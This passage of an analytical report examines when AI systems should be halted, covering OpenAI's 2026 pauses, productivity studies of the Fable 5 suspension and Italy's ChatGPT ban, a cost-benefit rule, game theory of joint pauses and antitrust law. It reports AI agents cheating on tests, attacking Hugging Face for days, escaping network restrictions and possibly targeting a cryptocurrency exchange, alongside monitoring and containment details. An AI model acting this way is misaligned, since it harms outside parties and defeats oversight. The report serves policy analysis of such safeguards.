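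On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and the company began stopping the tests. It then stopped running its most advanced models on research computers for any work in which they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided separately for each type of work whether to resume it.

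OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that work on customer-facing products continued.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had raised a second concern. It announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed the company to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's workloads were still off.

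The new safeguards were of three kinds:

- OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly, so that one breach should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.
- It expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to stop the activity.
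- It extended its alignment training to more stages of the process, with more attention to honesty and to cheating.

In this report's terms, the isolation and monitoring are mitigations, because they limit what a misbehaving model can reach and how long it can continue. Only the alignment training addresses the model's tendency to misbehave. OpenAI had reason to start with the mitigations, since it could build them in weeks and could not be sure that further training would work.

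Each type of work could resume once it met the new security requirements. The condition for the largest run was vaguer. OpenAI wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs first, but it did not give a figure or name an outside judge. Forlini noted at the time that outsiders could hardly judge the safeguards, because OpenAI had not yet published a full account of the attack.

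OpenAI was also changing the rules it was judging itself by. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the revision while much of the work was still on hold. A revision made sense, since the old monitoring had not covered the tests where the attack took place. But a company that can rewrite its restart criteria during a pause can also loosen them. In February, Anthropic had softened its own commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

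The July incident also showed how hard it would be to base a restart on test results. Many agents had reasoned about how OpenAI would score them. Most had already found the correct answer by cheating, but believed the scoring also checked how they had found it. Some therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a check that was not in OpenAI's version of the test.

The test conditions also differed from customer use. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the software and instructions that surround a model in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's users and partly explains why OpenAI left its products running. But a failure rate measured in one setting can therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 in another, which matters far more than whether the testers ran one million trials or three million.

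### The September escape and the return to work

On 20 September an agent working on an information-search task got around its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this escape, the first OpenAI had reported since announcing its new safeguards, suggested that the safeguards were insufficient. The harm seems to have been slight compared with July's.

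The monitoring worked better than the response. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody ended the run by hand until about two and a half hours later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the limit by about two hours. A restart test with a simulated escape, in which staff and software responded as they would to a real one, might have exposed this problem before training resumed.

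OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. This time it said publicly that it would resume once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done "additional red-teaming". It would not resume training the model that escaped, and instead planned a new run with improved alignment training.

The condition required both a named change and a test, which is better than requiring either alone. But it set no standard for the red-teaming. Almost any amount would count as "additional", and OpenAI did not say what it would do if the testers found something. The company also may not have known the full extent of the problem. Kahn reported that Transluce, an independent research firm, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

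A few days later, on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a more demanding approach, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI.

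Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. The public learned of it on 23 October, when OpenAI announced that it had tightened its controls and barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. As evidence for the new arrangements, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company built offline environments for its models and used its strongest models to attack them. The attacks exposed several kinds of weakness, including new routes to the internet.

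On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, the independent evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. The discovery suggests that OpenAI resumed with gaps it did not know about, although a vulnerability is not an escape and finding some is a sign that the testing was serious. If METR and Redwood Research had finished their work before 1 October, OpenAI could have closed those gaps before restarting.

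The record since then can reassure only gradually. Even if no agent escaped in the 22 days between the restart and the announcement, that would rule out only a rate above about one escape a week, by the rule of three and assuming the risk was the same each day. OpenAI would need about three years without an escape to show this way that the rate was below one a year, and by then it would be training quite different models. In practice it has to rely on red-teaming and on its understanding of the system.

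### Halts with no stated end

Critics of development pauses often object that proponents do not say what would end a pause. Hahn raised this objection to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*. The essay acknowledged that a credible pause needs rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but Hahn complained that it supplied none. Hahn called a pause "merely a deferral" unless it is clear how much alignment research would have to achieve, and how well people would have to understand the models, before development could resume.

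Hahn somewhat overstates what the essay asked for, since Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of a pause. The objection is still good, and it applies to developers' own statements. In September, OpenAI said the industry had not solved its problems "to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). Someone would have to define "sufficient" before a pause based on that statement could end.

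The objection applies less strongly to the halt of a single system. Such a halt usually follows a particular incident, so the people in charge can at least require that it not happen again. They may also have to act before they know what else to require. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX without knowing what changes would make it safe, and it would have been absurd to keep the aircraft flying until someone had listed those changes.

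However, an emergency justifies halting a system without criteria for its return for only a short time. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was to stand until the Commerce Department sent another letter, and the specific terms on which it ended have not been disclosed. The FAA published its proposed conditions for the 737 MAX's return in August 2020, more than three months before the aircraft returned, and invited comments. Pilots, engineers and relatives of crash victims could object while the FAA still had time to change the conditions.

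## What a halt costs and when it beats repair in service

During a halt, users lose whatever the system gave them that they cannot get elsewhere. Researchers can seldom measure this loss, because companies rarely switch off a popular product without warning. Two government orders gave them a chance to try. One led to the Fable 5 suspension in June 2026, and the other led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from Italy for four weeks in 2023. Both created natural experiments, in which researchers compare people who lost a product because of an outside event with people who did not.

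### Programmers who lost Fable 5

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the 19-day suspension to test whether programmers finish more work with models that score better on coding benchmarks. The result also serves as an estimate of how much work the halt kept one group of users from finishing.

The data come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A programmer proposes a change as a pull request, and someone with permission can merge it into the project. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped. Hua used these lines to identify 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model that stayed available, and had no recorded use of Fable 5. The main measure was the merge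 rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

Hua calculated the change in Fable 5 users' merge rate between the periods with and without the model, then subtracted the control group's change over the same periods. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a holiday. It assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the suspension.

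The developers switched almost at once. Before the suspension, 82.3% of their pull requests that credited Claude named Fable 5. During it, 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 came back, its share recovered only to 26.9%. This might mean many people hadn't missed it, but Anthropic was limiting subscribers' use of Fable 5 in the first week and had just released another model. Also, about a third of the pull requests in that period credited Claude without naming a model.

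Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. For every 100 pull requests, the halt may have meant one or two fewer merged within a week, though the data are also compatible with no loss or a loss of about four. The developers did not slow down during the halt. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the halt and 5.2 after it.

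The merge rate is a weak measure of useful work, however. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of those merged were merged by the same person who wrote them, and 90% of the sample had no approval from any other account. A merge therefore shows mainly that the author was satisfied. The rate was also above 90% before Fable 5 came out, so a better model could raise it only slightly. Hua also checked how many pull requests developers merged within an hour, a measure with more room to rise, and again found no change. None of these measures would show that a programmer had spent an extra evening correcting the weaker model's code.

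The method could also have missed a small loss from the halt. As a check, Hua compared the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5's release, when neither group had the model. The two groups should have changed by the same amount, but their changes differed by 2.6 points. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the estimated effect of the halt. One of the alternative calculations, which covered all the developers' pull requests and weighted developers equally, did find a statistically significant benefit of 3.6 points from Fable 5.

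These developers also had very little time to come to depend on Fable 5. Only 14% of all the pull requests they submitted in its first three days, including those that did not credit Claude, named Fable 5. The Pentagon's experience with Claude suggests that a halt would have been more disruptive after a year, once organisations had tested the model, trained staff to use it and built it into other software.

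Hua attributes the small effect to programmers mostly giving agents tasks that the older model can already do. Five ordinary model upgrades in 2026 support this. Developers who moved to the newer model merged 0.9 points less of their work within a week (interval −1.9 to +0.2), although the newer models scored higher on the benchmark. If the explanation is right, programmers should usually lose little when a model is rolled back one version.

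### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, mainly because of privacy concerns. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) restates the reasons for the 2023 order halting ChatGPT. OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected, and had no legal basis for using the data to train its models. ChatGPT gave out false information about people and had no age check. OpenAI intended it only for users over 13, but without a check, children might see unsuitable answers. *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), by the Italian news agency AGI, reports that a data breach had affected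 users' conversations and subscribers' payment details ten days before the order.

The authority set its terms for ChatGPT's return less than two weeks after the order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, and OpenAI had to complete seven of them by 30 April. It had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training;
- show that notice to users when they signed up or returned;
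- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data;
- let users object to this training;
- let other people object to the use of their data too;
- let people correct false information that ChatGPT produced about them, or have their data erased if correction was technically impossible;
- ask users' ages and turn away minors.

The other two measures were a plan for real age verification, due by 31 May, and a public information campaign. An accompanying press release, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), said that the order would no longer be urgent once OpenAI met the April deadline. Fortune (2023) reported on 28 April that ChatGPT was back.

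These terms were clearer than those for Fable 5. Most were specific changes of the kind discussed earlier, which a developer can complete without repairing the model. OpenAI said that correcting false information was "technically impossible" for now and offered erasure instead, according to The Next Web (2023). The age check accepted whatever age a user typed in. ChatGPT returned with better privacy controls and the same tendency to make things up. The authority had not treated that tendency as a reason to keep ChatGPT offline, and its investigation continued, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) noted.

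### What the ban did to Italian programmers

The most dramatic estimate of lost output appeared while the ban was still in force. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Their preferred measure was releases, which are finished versions of software that others can download. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% published a release on a typical day. In Italy, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, in the first two working days after the ban, and then recovered.

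The halving is weak evidence. Releases are rare, and the margin of error allows for a true fall of about 10% to 90%. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and neither did releases by developers who listed no organisation. A release usually comes at the end of longer work, so some developers may only have postponed theirs by a few days.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that people had lost time looking for ways around the ban. Italian Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide the country a user is in, jumped on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to a network that hides users' identities, rose by about 9% over the week. A halt limited to one country therefore does not bring use there to zero. VPNs would not have helped anyone reach Fable 5, because Anthropic had switched it off everywhere.

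Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. Overall output did not change significantly. Experienced users closed somewhat fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks), while less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's code was often wrong and beginners had trouble noticing. The researchers also could not rule out that ChatGPT had been distracting these users.

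In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. They studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, including all of Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four weeks after it. Productivity, measured as the total of new projects, code changes and pull requests, fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban and by 8.7% in its first week. It fell most among the newest quarter of users, by 15.2%, and theirs had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. The study also found weaker evidence that developers took up fewer new programming languages.

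The two teams disagree about beginners, perhaps partly because they measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user did in a week. Someone who made three code changes a day instead of six would show no decline on the first measure and a large one on the second. The teams also defined beginners differently. Neither difference fully explains why one team found a gain and the other a loss. The estimate by Bonabi and colleagues is more useful for a halt that lasts weeks, because they observed the whole ban and the return of service.

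The researchers even disagree about which alternatives Italians had. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that no rival general chatbot was available in Italy at the time, since Bard didn't launch in Europe until July 2023 and Claude until May 2024. These dates make Bonabi and colleagues' account more convincing. GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant, was available, but they found no sign that many people had switched to it.

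If the results of the two natural experiments are right, they are fairly consistent with each other. Programmers who lost Fable 5 could move to a model nearly as good, and their measured output hardly changed, while output fell by perhaps 6% among those who lost ChatGPT and had few legal substitutes.

Neither figure measures what would be lost in a moratorium on all capable models. The developers in Hua's study kept working with Opus 4.8, which such a moratorium would also have switched off. Italian programmers were closer to that situation because they seem to have had few alternatives to ChatGPT, but the tool they lost was only four months old and much weaker than current models. Agents now do whole programming tasks that people did themselves in 2023. Both experiments also cover only programmers who share their work publicly, so they don't show how much a halt would disrupt a hospital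 or an emergency service.

### When the harm moves with the users

Users who switch to another system during a halt may meet the same fault there. Let m be the share of the halted system's harm that moves elsewhere. If q is the share of its uses that move, and p′ and s′ are the failure rate and average severity on the substitute, then

m = q × (p′ × s′) / (p × s)

If three-quarters of uses move to a system with the same fault, m is 0.75 and the halt prevents only a quarter of the harm. If the substitute lacks the fault, m is zero no matter how many people switch.

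When the substitute is worse, m can be greater than 1, and the halt then increases total harm. In Gray Swan's tests of cheating, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, about five times as often. Suppose OpenAI halted Astra because of its cheating, and each case of cheating did the same damage on either model. If more than about a fifth of Astra's work moved to Fable 5.2, there would be more cheating than before the halt. If the work moved to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs, cheating would increase once more than about 1.3% of it moved.

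The share of ordinary users who switch is a poor guide to m when the harm comes from attackers. An office worker may wait for a familiar model to return, but someone trying to break into a computer network has good reason to try every other model and settle on the one with the weakest safeguards. For deliberate misuse, m depends mostly on whether any available system offers the same help.

The dispute over how dangerous Fable 5's jailbreak was is largely about m. If Anthropic's account is right, m was close to 1, because Opus 4.8, which most of Hua's developers switched to, offered the same help. If the NSA's account is right, m was much lower.

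### A rule for deciding

A halt is worth its cost if the harm it prevents is greater than what people lose. Per day, that condition is

N × p × s × (1 − m) > B + C/T

The left side is the expected harm, calculated with the formula given at the start, minus the harm that moves elsewhere. B is the daily benefit users lose, minus what they get from substitutes. C is the one-off loss from switching to another system and back, and T is the length of the halt in days.

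Good substitutes affect both sides of this inequality. They make B smaller, so less is lost by halting, but if they share the fault they also make m larger, so the halt achieves less. A halt that causes little loss is therefore not necessarily worthwhile. The best candidate for a halt is a system whose users can move to something that does the same job without the fault.

Two invented cases illustrate the rule. In the first, an AI agent does 200,000 bookkeeping tasks a day. After an update, it starts overwriting customers' records in one task in 2,000, and each failure costs $4,000 on average. Engineers cannot find the cause or write a filter that recognises the harmful commands, and the previous version can no longer read the customers' files. If the company halts the agent, 30% of the work moves to a rival that fails a tenth as often, so m is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The company expects a repair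 to take ten days.

The second case is the chatbot from the earlier example, with ten million uses a day and one failure per million uses. Each failure costs $5,000 on average. If the developer halts the chatbot for ten days, as in the first case, 80% of its uses move to rivals with the same fault, and users lose an average of one cent of benefit per original use.

| | Bookkeeping agent | Chatbot |
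|---|---|---|
| Harm per day in service | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| Share of harm that moves elsewhere | 3% | 80% |
| Harm a halt prevents per day | $388,000 | $10,000 |
| Benefit lost per day | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Switching costs, spread over ten days | $100,000 per day | $20,000 per day |
| Better choice | Halt | Keep running |

The company should halt the agent, because a halt would prevent $388,000 of harm a day at a cost of $300,000. But if the repair takes less than about five days, the halt would cost more than it prevented, because switching costs $1 million in total. In practice, many customers would wait out a short halt without switching, which would lower the cost of the halt.

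The chatbot should stay on. A halt would cost $120,000 a day and prevent only $50,000 of harm, even if none of that harm moved elsewhere. The filter described earlier is a better option because it is slightly safer than a halt and lets people keep using the chatbot. About seven of the ten daily failures would remain with the filter, compared with eight after a halt, all on rival systems.

As the chatbot case shows, a developer can usually do something about a problem without halting the system, so it should compare the halt with the best mitigation it could apply while the system runs. The bookkeeping company had no such mitigation, which is a large part of the reason to halt the agent. The developer can also apply the rule to one function at a time. If a single function causes most of the harm and provides little of the benefit, switching off only that function may satisfy the rule even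 when a full halt would not.

The rule depends on estimates, and even a good forecast of p can be wrong by a factor of ten. If the agent's true failure rate were a tenth of the estimate, a halt would prevent only about $39,000 of harm a day and would be a mistake. The chatbot decision is less sensitive to such an error, since the cost of a halt would still slightly exceed its benefit if the failure rate were ten times higher. A calculation like this is most useful for finding which estimate the decision depends on, so that engineers can work on that one first.

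A total in dollars also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A system may benefit its users but harm other people, such as the Dutch families whom a tax algorithm flagged for fraud. A government may reasonably give extra weight to people who never chose to use the system.

Hua's results suggest that B was small among programmers for Fable 5, so even a modest safety gain could have justified the suspension. But they leave out Anthropic's lost revenue and the security specialists who wanted the model for defensive work. They also provide no evidence about m or s, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

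### Learning from use

Keeping a system running lets its developer learn from its failures, a benefit the rule leaves out. OpenAI, for example, discovered GPT-4o's flattery and some misbehaviour in its long-running model only once people were using the models.

If evidence from use speeds up the repair, a halt can make the fault last longer. Suppose engineers could repair the chatbot's fault in ten days while it was running but would need 30 days without live data. Keeping the chatbot in service would allow about 100 more failures, causing $500,000 of harm. Halting it would prevent some of those failures but cost users $3 million in lost benefits over the 30 days. For a fault like this, repair in service is better.

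This argument assumes that somebody notices the failures, traces them to the system and can act before they do too much damage. That is likely when a programmer's code stops working, but less so when a person wrongly loses a benefit without knowing that an algorithm was involved. Six years of using its algorithm did not prevent the Dutch tax authority from making about 26,000 wrongful accusations.

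Severe and irreversible harm is a more fundamental problem for the argument. Suppose a model has a one-in-100,000 chance each day of helping someone cause an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected harm is ten deaths a day, but the chance of a whole year without an epidemic is about 99.6%. By the rule of three, that clean year would rule out only a daily risk above about 0.8%, some 800 times the true figure. The developer would have an excellent safety record but almost no evidence about this risk, and the first clear evidence from use might be the epidemic itself.

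Supporters of repair in service can answer that developers also learn from near misses. For example, a monitor may catch a user asking for parts of a pathogen design, and engineers can use the attempt to improve the safeguards before anyone is hurt. This is useful, but only for attempts the monitor recognises, and the most dangerous user may be the one who has found a way past it. Red-teamers can look for such gaps on an isolated copy of the model, where a successful attack harms nobody. That is a better way to learn about this kind of fault than leaving the dangerous function open to the public.

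A halt is easier to reverse than an epidemic, so a developer who cannot estimate p has good reason to halt first and investigate afterwards, if the investigation has some chance of settling the question. Without that chance, the halt becomes permanent and the losses it causes keep growing.

Even for catastrophic harm, the result depends on m. If an attacker can get the same pathogen design from a rival's model or a downloaded copy, switching off one company's system may save very few lives.

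## Why rival developers do not stop together

When one company halts a faulty system, its users and its attackers can move to a rival's. If every developer whose models shared the fault stopped at once, the share of harm that moves elsewhere, m in the earlier formula, would fall to whatever open-weight copies and foreign models could supply. The developers would also not lose customers to one another. A joint halt therefore looks better for everyone than a lone one, but developers have mostly stopped alone or not at all. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two explanations, which call for different remedies.

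### Two games

Suppose two rival developers must each decide whether to stop or continue. Stopping could mean withdrawing a deployed model or ending the training of a new one, and the arithmetic is the same for both. The table shows what one developer gets for each pair of choices, on an invented scale that combines profit and safety.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
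| Both stop | 3 | 3 |
| This developer continues, the rival stops | 4 | 2 |
| This developer stops, the rival continues | 0 | 0 |
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by continuing, whatever its rival does: it gets 4 points instead of 3 if the rival stops, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. Both developers therefore continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped. Trusting the rival to stop doesn't change this. If q is the probability that the rival stops, stopping is worth 3q on average and continuing is worth 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q, which is always one point more.

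The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Here a developer that continues alone gets only 2, perhaps because an accident with the faulty model would ruin the company. Continuing is now worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, so stopping is the better choice if 3q > 1 + q, that is, if the rival is more than 50% likely to stop.

That threshold becomes harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a developer has five rivals and stopping benefits it only if all of them stop. If each rival independently stops with probability q, then q⁵ must exceed 0.5, so the developer must be about 87% confident in each rival. At 80% each, the chance that all five stop is only 33%. Five rivals is a realistic number. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a White House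 economic official, who in March 2026 counted "at least five frontier AI labs" (developers of the most advanced models). Each of five American developers has four domestic rivals, and a single Chinese developer would be the fifth.

Assuming that developers decide independently probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Developers watch one another, so one company's decision to stop could make others more likely to stop. A joint halt might also hold even if one developer refused to join, as long as its model was too weak to matter.

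The remedy depends on which game the developers are in. In a stag hunt, they need only good evidence that the others will stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, they need either a penalty of more than one point for continuing or repeated rounds in which rivals can punish betrayal. If the same rivals face the same choice repeatedly, and any betrayal ends cooperation for good, a developer that continues alone gains one point now and loses two in every later round. Stopping is then worthwhile as long as each round matters to the developer at least a third as much as the one before. Halts of deployed models could work like this, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. A development pause fits less well, since a company that trained in secret might gain so large a lead that there would be no next round.

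### Which game developers are in

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes the pessimistic view in its title. Public calls for a joint stop cannot settle which game the developers are in, because in both games everyone prefers stopping together to continuing together. The answer depends on what a developer would do once it was sure that the others had stopped.

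Anthropic's statements fit both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expected to slow or pause development if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, which is how a company in a stag hunt would behave. But the essay describes the incentive to defect quietly as "enormous", because whoever continued could inherit the lead, which is the payoff of a prisoner's dilemma. A company may sincerely believe that it would stop if its rivals did but that they would keep going, and if every company believes this, they all continue.

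Better evidence would come from measuring whether customers who move to a rival during a halt come back afterwards. If most do, a developer that continues alone gains only briefly, and the stag hunt is the better model. The Fable 5 suspension provides little evidence on this, since most of the programmers in Hua's study moved to another Anthropic model and the company kept their business. Lawsuits, insurance premiums and cancelled contracts would also show whether a developer that keeps a known fault in service loses money by doing so.

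The strongest evidence that developers are in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma would be a developer withdrawing its own model soon after a rival did, without being ordered to, and leaving it off while the rival's customers were looking for a replacement. A sales campaign aimed at those customers would suggest a prisoner's dilemma. Developers' attitudes to inspection would also be evidence, because a company in a stag hunt gains by proving that it has stopped and should be willing to open its own data centres first, whereas a company in a prisoner's dilemma wants to inspect everyone else.

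### The facial recognition halts of 2020

In June 2020 three large technology companies turned away from selling facial recognition to US police within four days of one another. A police officer in Minneapolis had murdered George Floyd two weeks earlier, and protesters and researchers were warning that the software made more mistakes on Black faces and could help police track demonstrators. The companies announced their decisions separately:

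- IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software to any customer.
- Amazon barred police on 10 June from using the facial recognition in its Rekognition service for one year. Organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children kept their access.
- Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed its use. It added that it was not selling to them at the time.

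Only Amazon's decision was a halt in the strict sense. IBM left the market, and Microsoft promised not to enter part of it.

None of them gave up much money. Amazon's best-known police customer was a sheriff's office in Oregon. Specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI did not stop. Clearview sells police a search engine for faces, built from billions of photos on the web, and would have lost most of its business by stopping. The payoff of 0 for a company that stops alone in the two games therefore fits Clearview much better than Amazon, which lost a minor product line and gained some goodwill. A company like Amazon may stop regardless of what its rivals do. Developers of language models are mostly in Clearview's position when asked to withdraw their main model, and in Amazon's when asked to withdraw a minor feature.

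Because the specialists carried on, most police forces could keep using the software they already had. In January 2020, Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, over a theft he did not commit, after a false match by software from DataWorks Plus, which did not join the halts. In February 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. The three companies' decisions could do almost nothing to prevent mistakes like these.

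The accuracy gap narrowed, but much of the documented improvement came before the halts. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photo. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 34.7% for IBM, 34.5% for the Chinese company Megvii, and 20.8% for Microsoft. For lighter-skinned men, every product's error rate was below 1%. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a little over a year later, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17% for IBM, 4% for Megvii, and 1.5% for Microsoft. Amazon's product, which the original audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31% for the same group.

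That comparison is good evidence that the public audit caused the improvement, since the companies it named improved while Amazon, which it had not named, was still about where IBM and Megvii had started. Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training data. The companies made all of these fixes while their systems stayed in use. These improvements do not show that police searches became equally accurate, because guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. The best algorithms had much smaller gaps, and accuracy has improved considerably since, as suppliers adopted better neural networks and competed for rankings in NIST's tests.

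Large gaps between racial groups have nevertheless persisted in software that police use. In December 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published a test of the algorithm police were using to search their national database. At one setting, the algorithm returned false matches in about 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

The three companies have since handled their promises differently. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in May 2021 and had not announced an end to it four years later. Microsoft barred US police in 2024 from using its cloud version of OpenAI's models for facial recognition. Five years after Microsoft made its promise, Congress had still not passed the law the company was waiting for. IBM took a contract in 2023 to work on a British government biometrics system that includes face matching for police and immigration officers.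 It said this was consistent with its promise because the product was not general-purpose. Virginia effectively barred local police from using the technology in 2021, then allowed them to use it again from July 2022 if the software scored at least 98% in a NIST evaluation, with little variation between demographic groups.

### A scheme for pausing together

The companies of 2020 had no plan for what would trigger a halt or who else should join it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one for developers of advanced AI in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

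1. Evaluators test a model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If it fails, its developer stops training it further. The developer also pauses the development and deployment of similar models and withholds related research.
3. Other developers receive a warning and pause their own similar models.
4. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

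The scheme covers both development and deployment, so it could pause either. Its reach depends on how the word "similar" is interpreted. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If that ability had counted as dangerous, the scheme would have required all three companies to pause. None would have had to pause if evaluators had decided that such a widely shared ability was not dangerous enough to count. Either result would have treated the rivals alike, unlike the June halt.

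Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the pause, which differ in what makes developers comply. This also affects how much developers risk violating antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. The table gives Felstead's assessment of that risk in the United States.

| Version | What holds developers to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
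| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn some kinds "per se", without considering the justification, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is in form an agreement by competitors to supply less.

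The mutual auditor reduces this antitrust problem but doesn't remove it. Developers would promise nothing to one another, but if one company's model failed its evaluation, the others would still have to stop once the auditor notified them. Felstead suggests that independent, objective evaluations could help persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.

Even then, safety might not count as a benefit. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The engineers' association had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. A court might be more lenient with AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt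 people who never bought their products. Their lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general and private parties, which a sympathetic federal government could not stop.

Felstead also notes that commitments, notices, verification and consequences for defectors make a pause hold, but they are the same evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an agreement. The legal problem is therefore worst if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would need penalties to enforce a pause. In a stag hunt, each company could announce its own decision and wait for the others to follow, as IBM, Amazon and Microsoft did in effect. Antitrust law hardly restricts that, so it cannot explain why developers so seldom stop by themselves.

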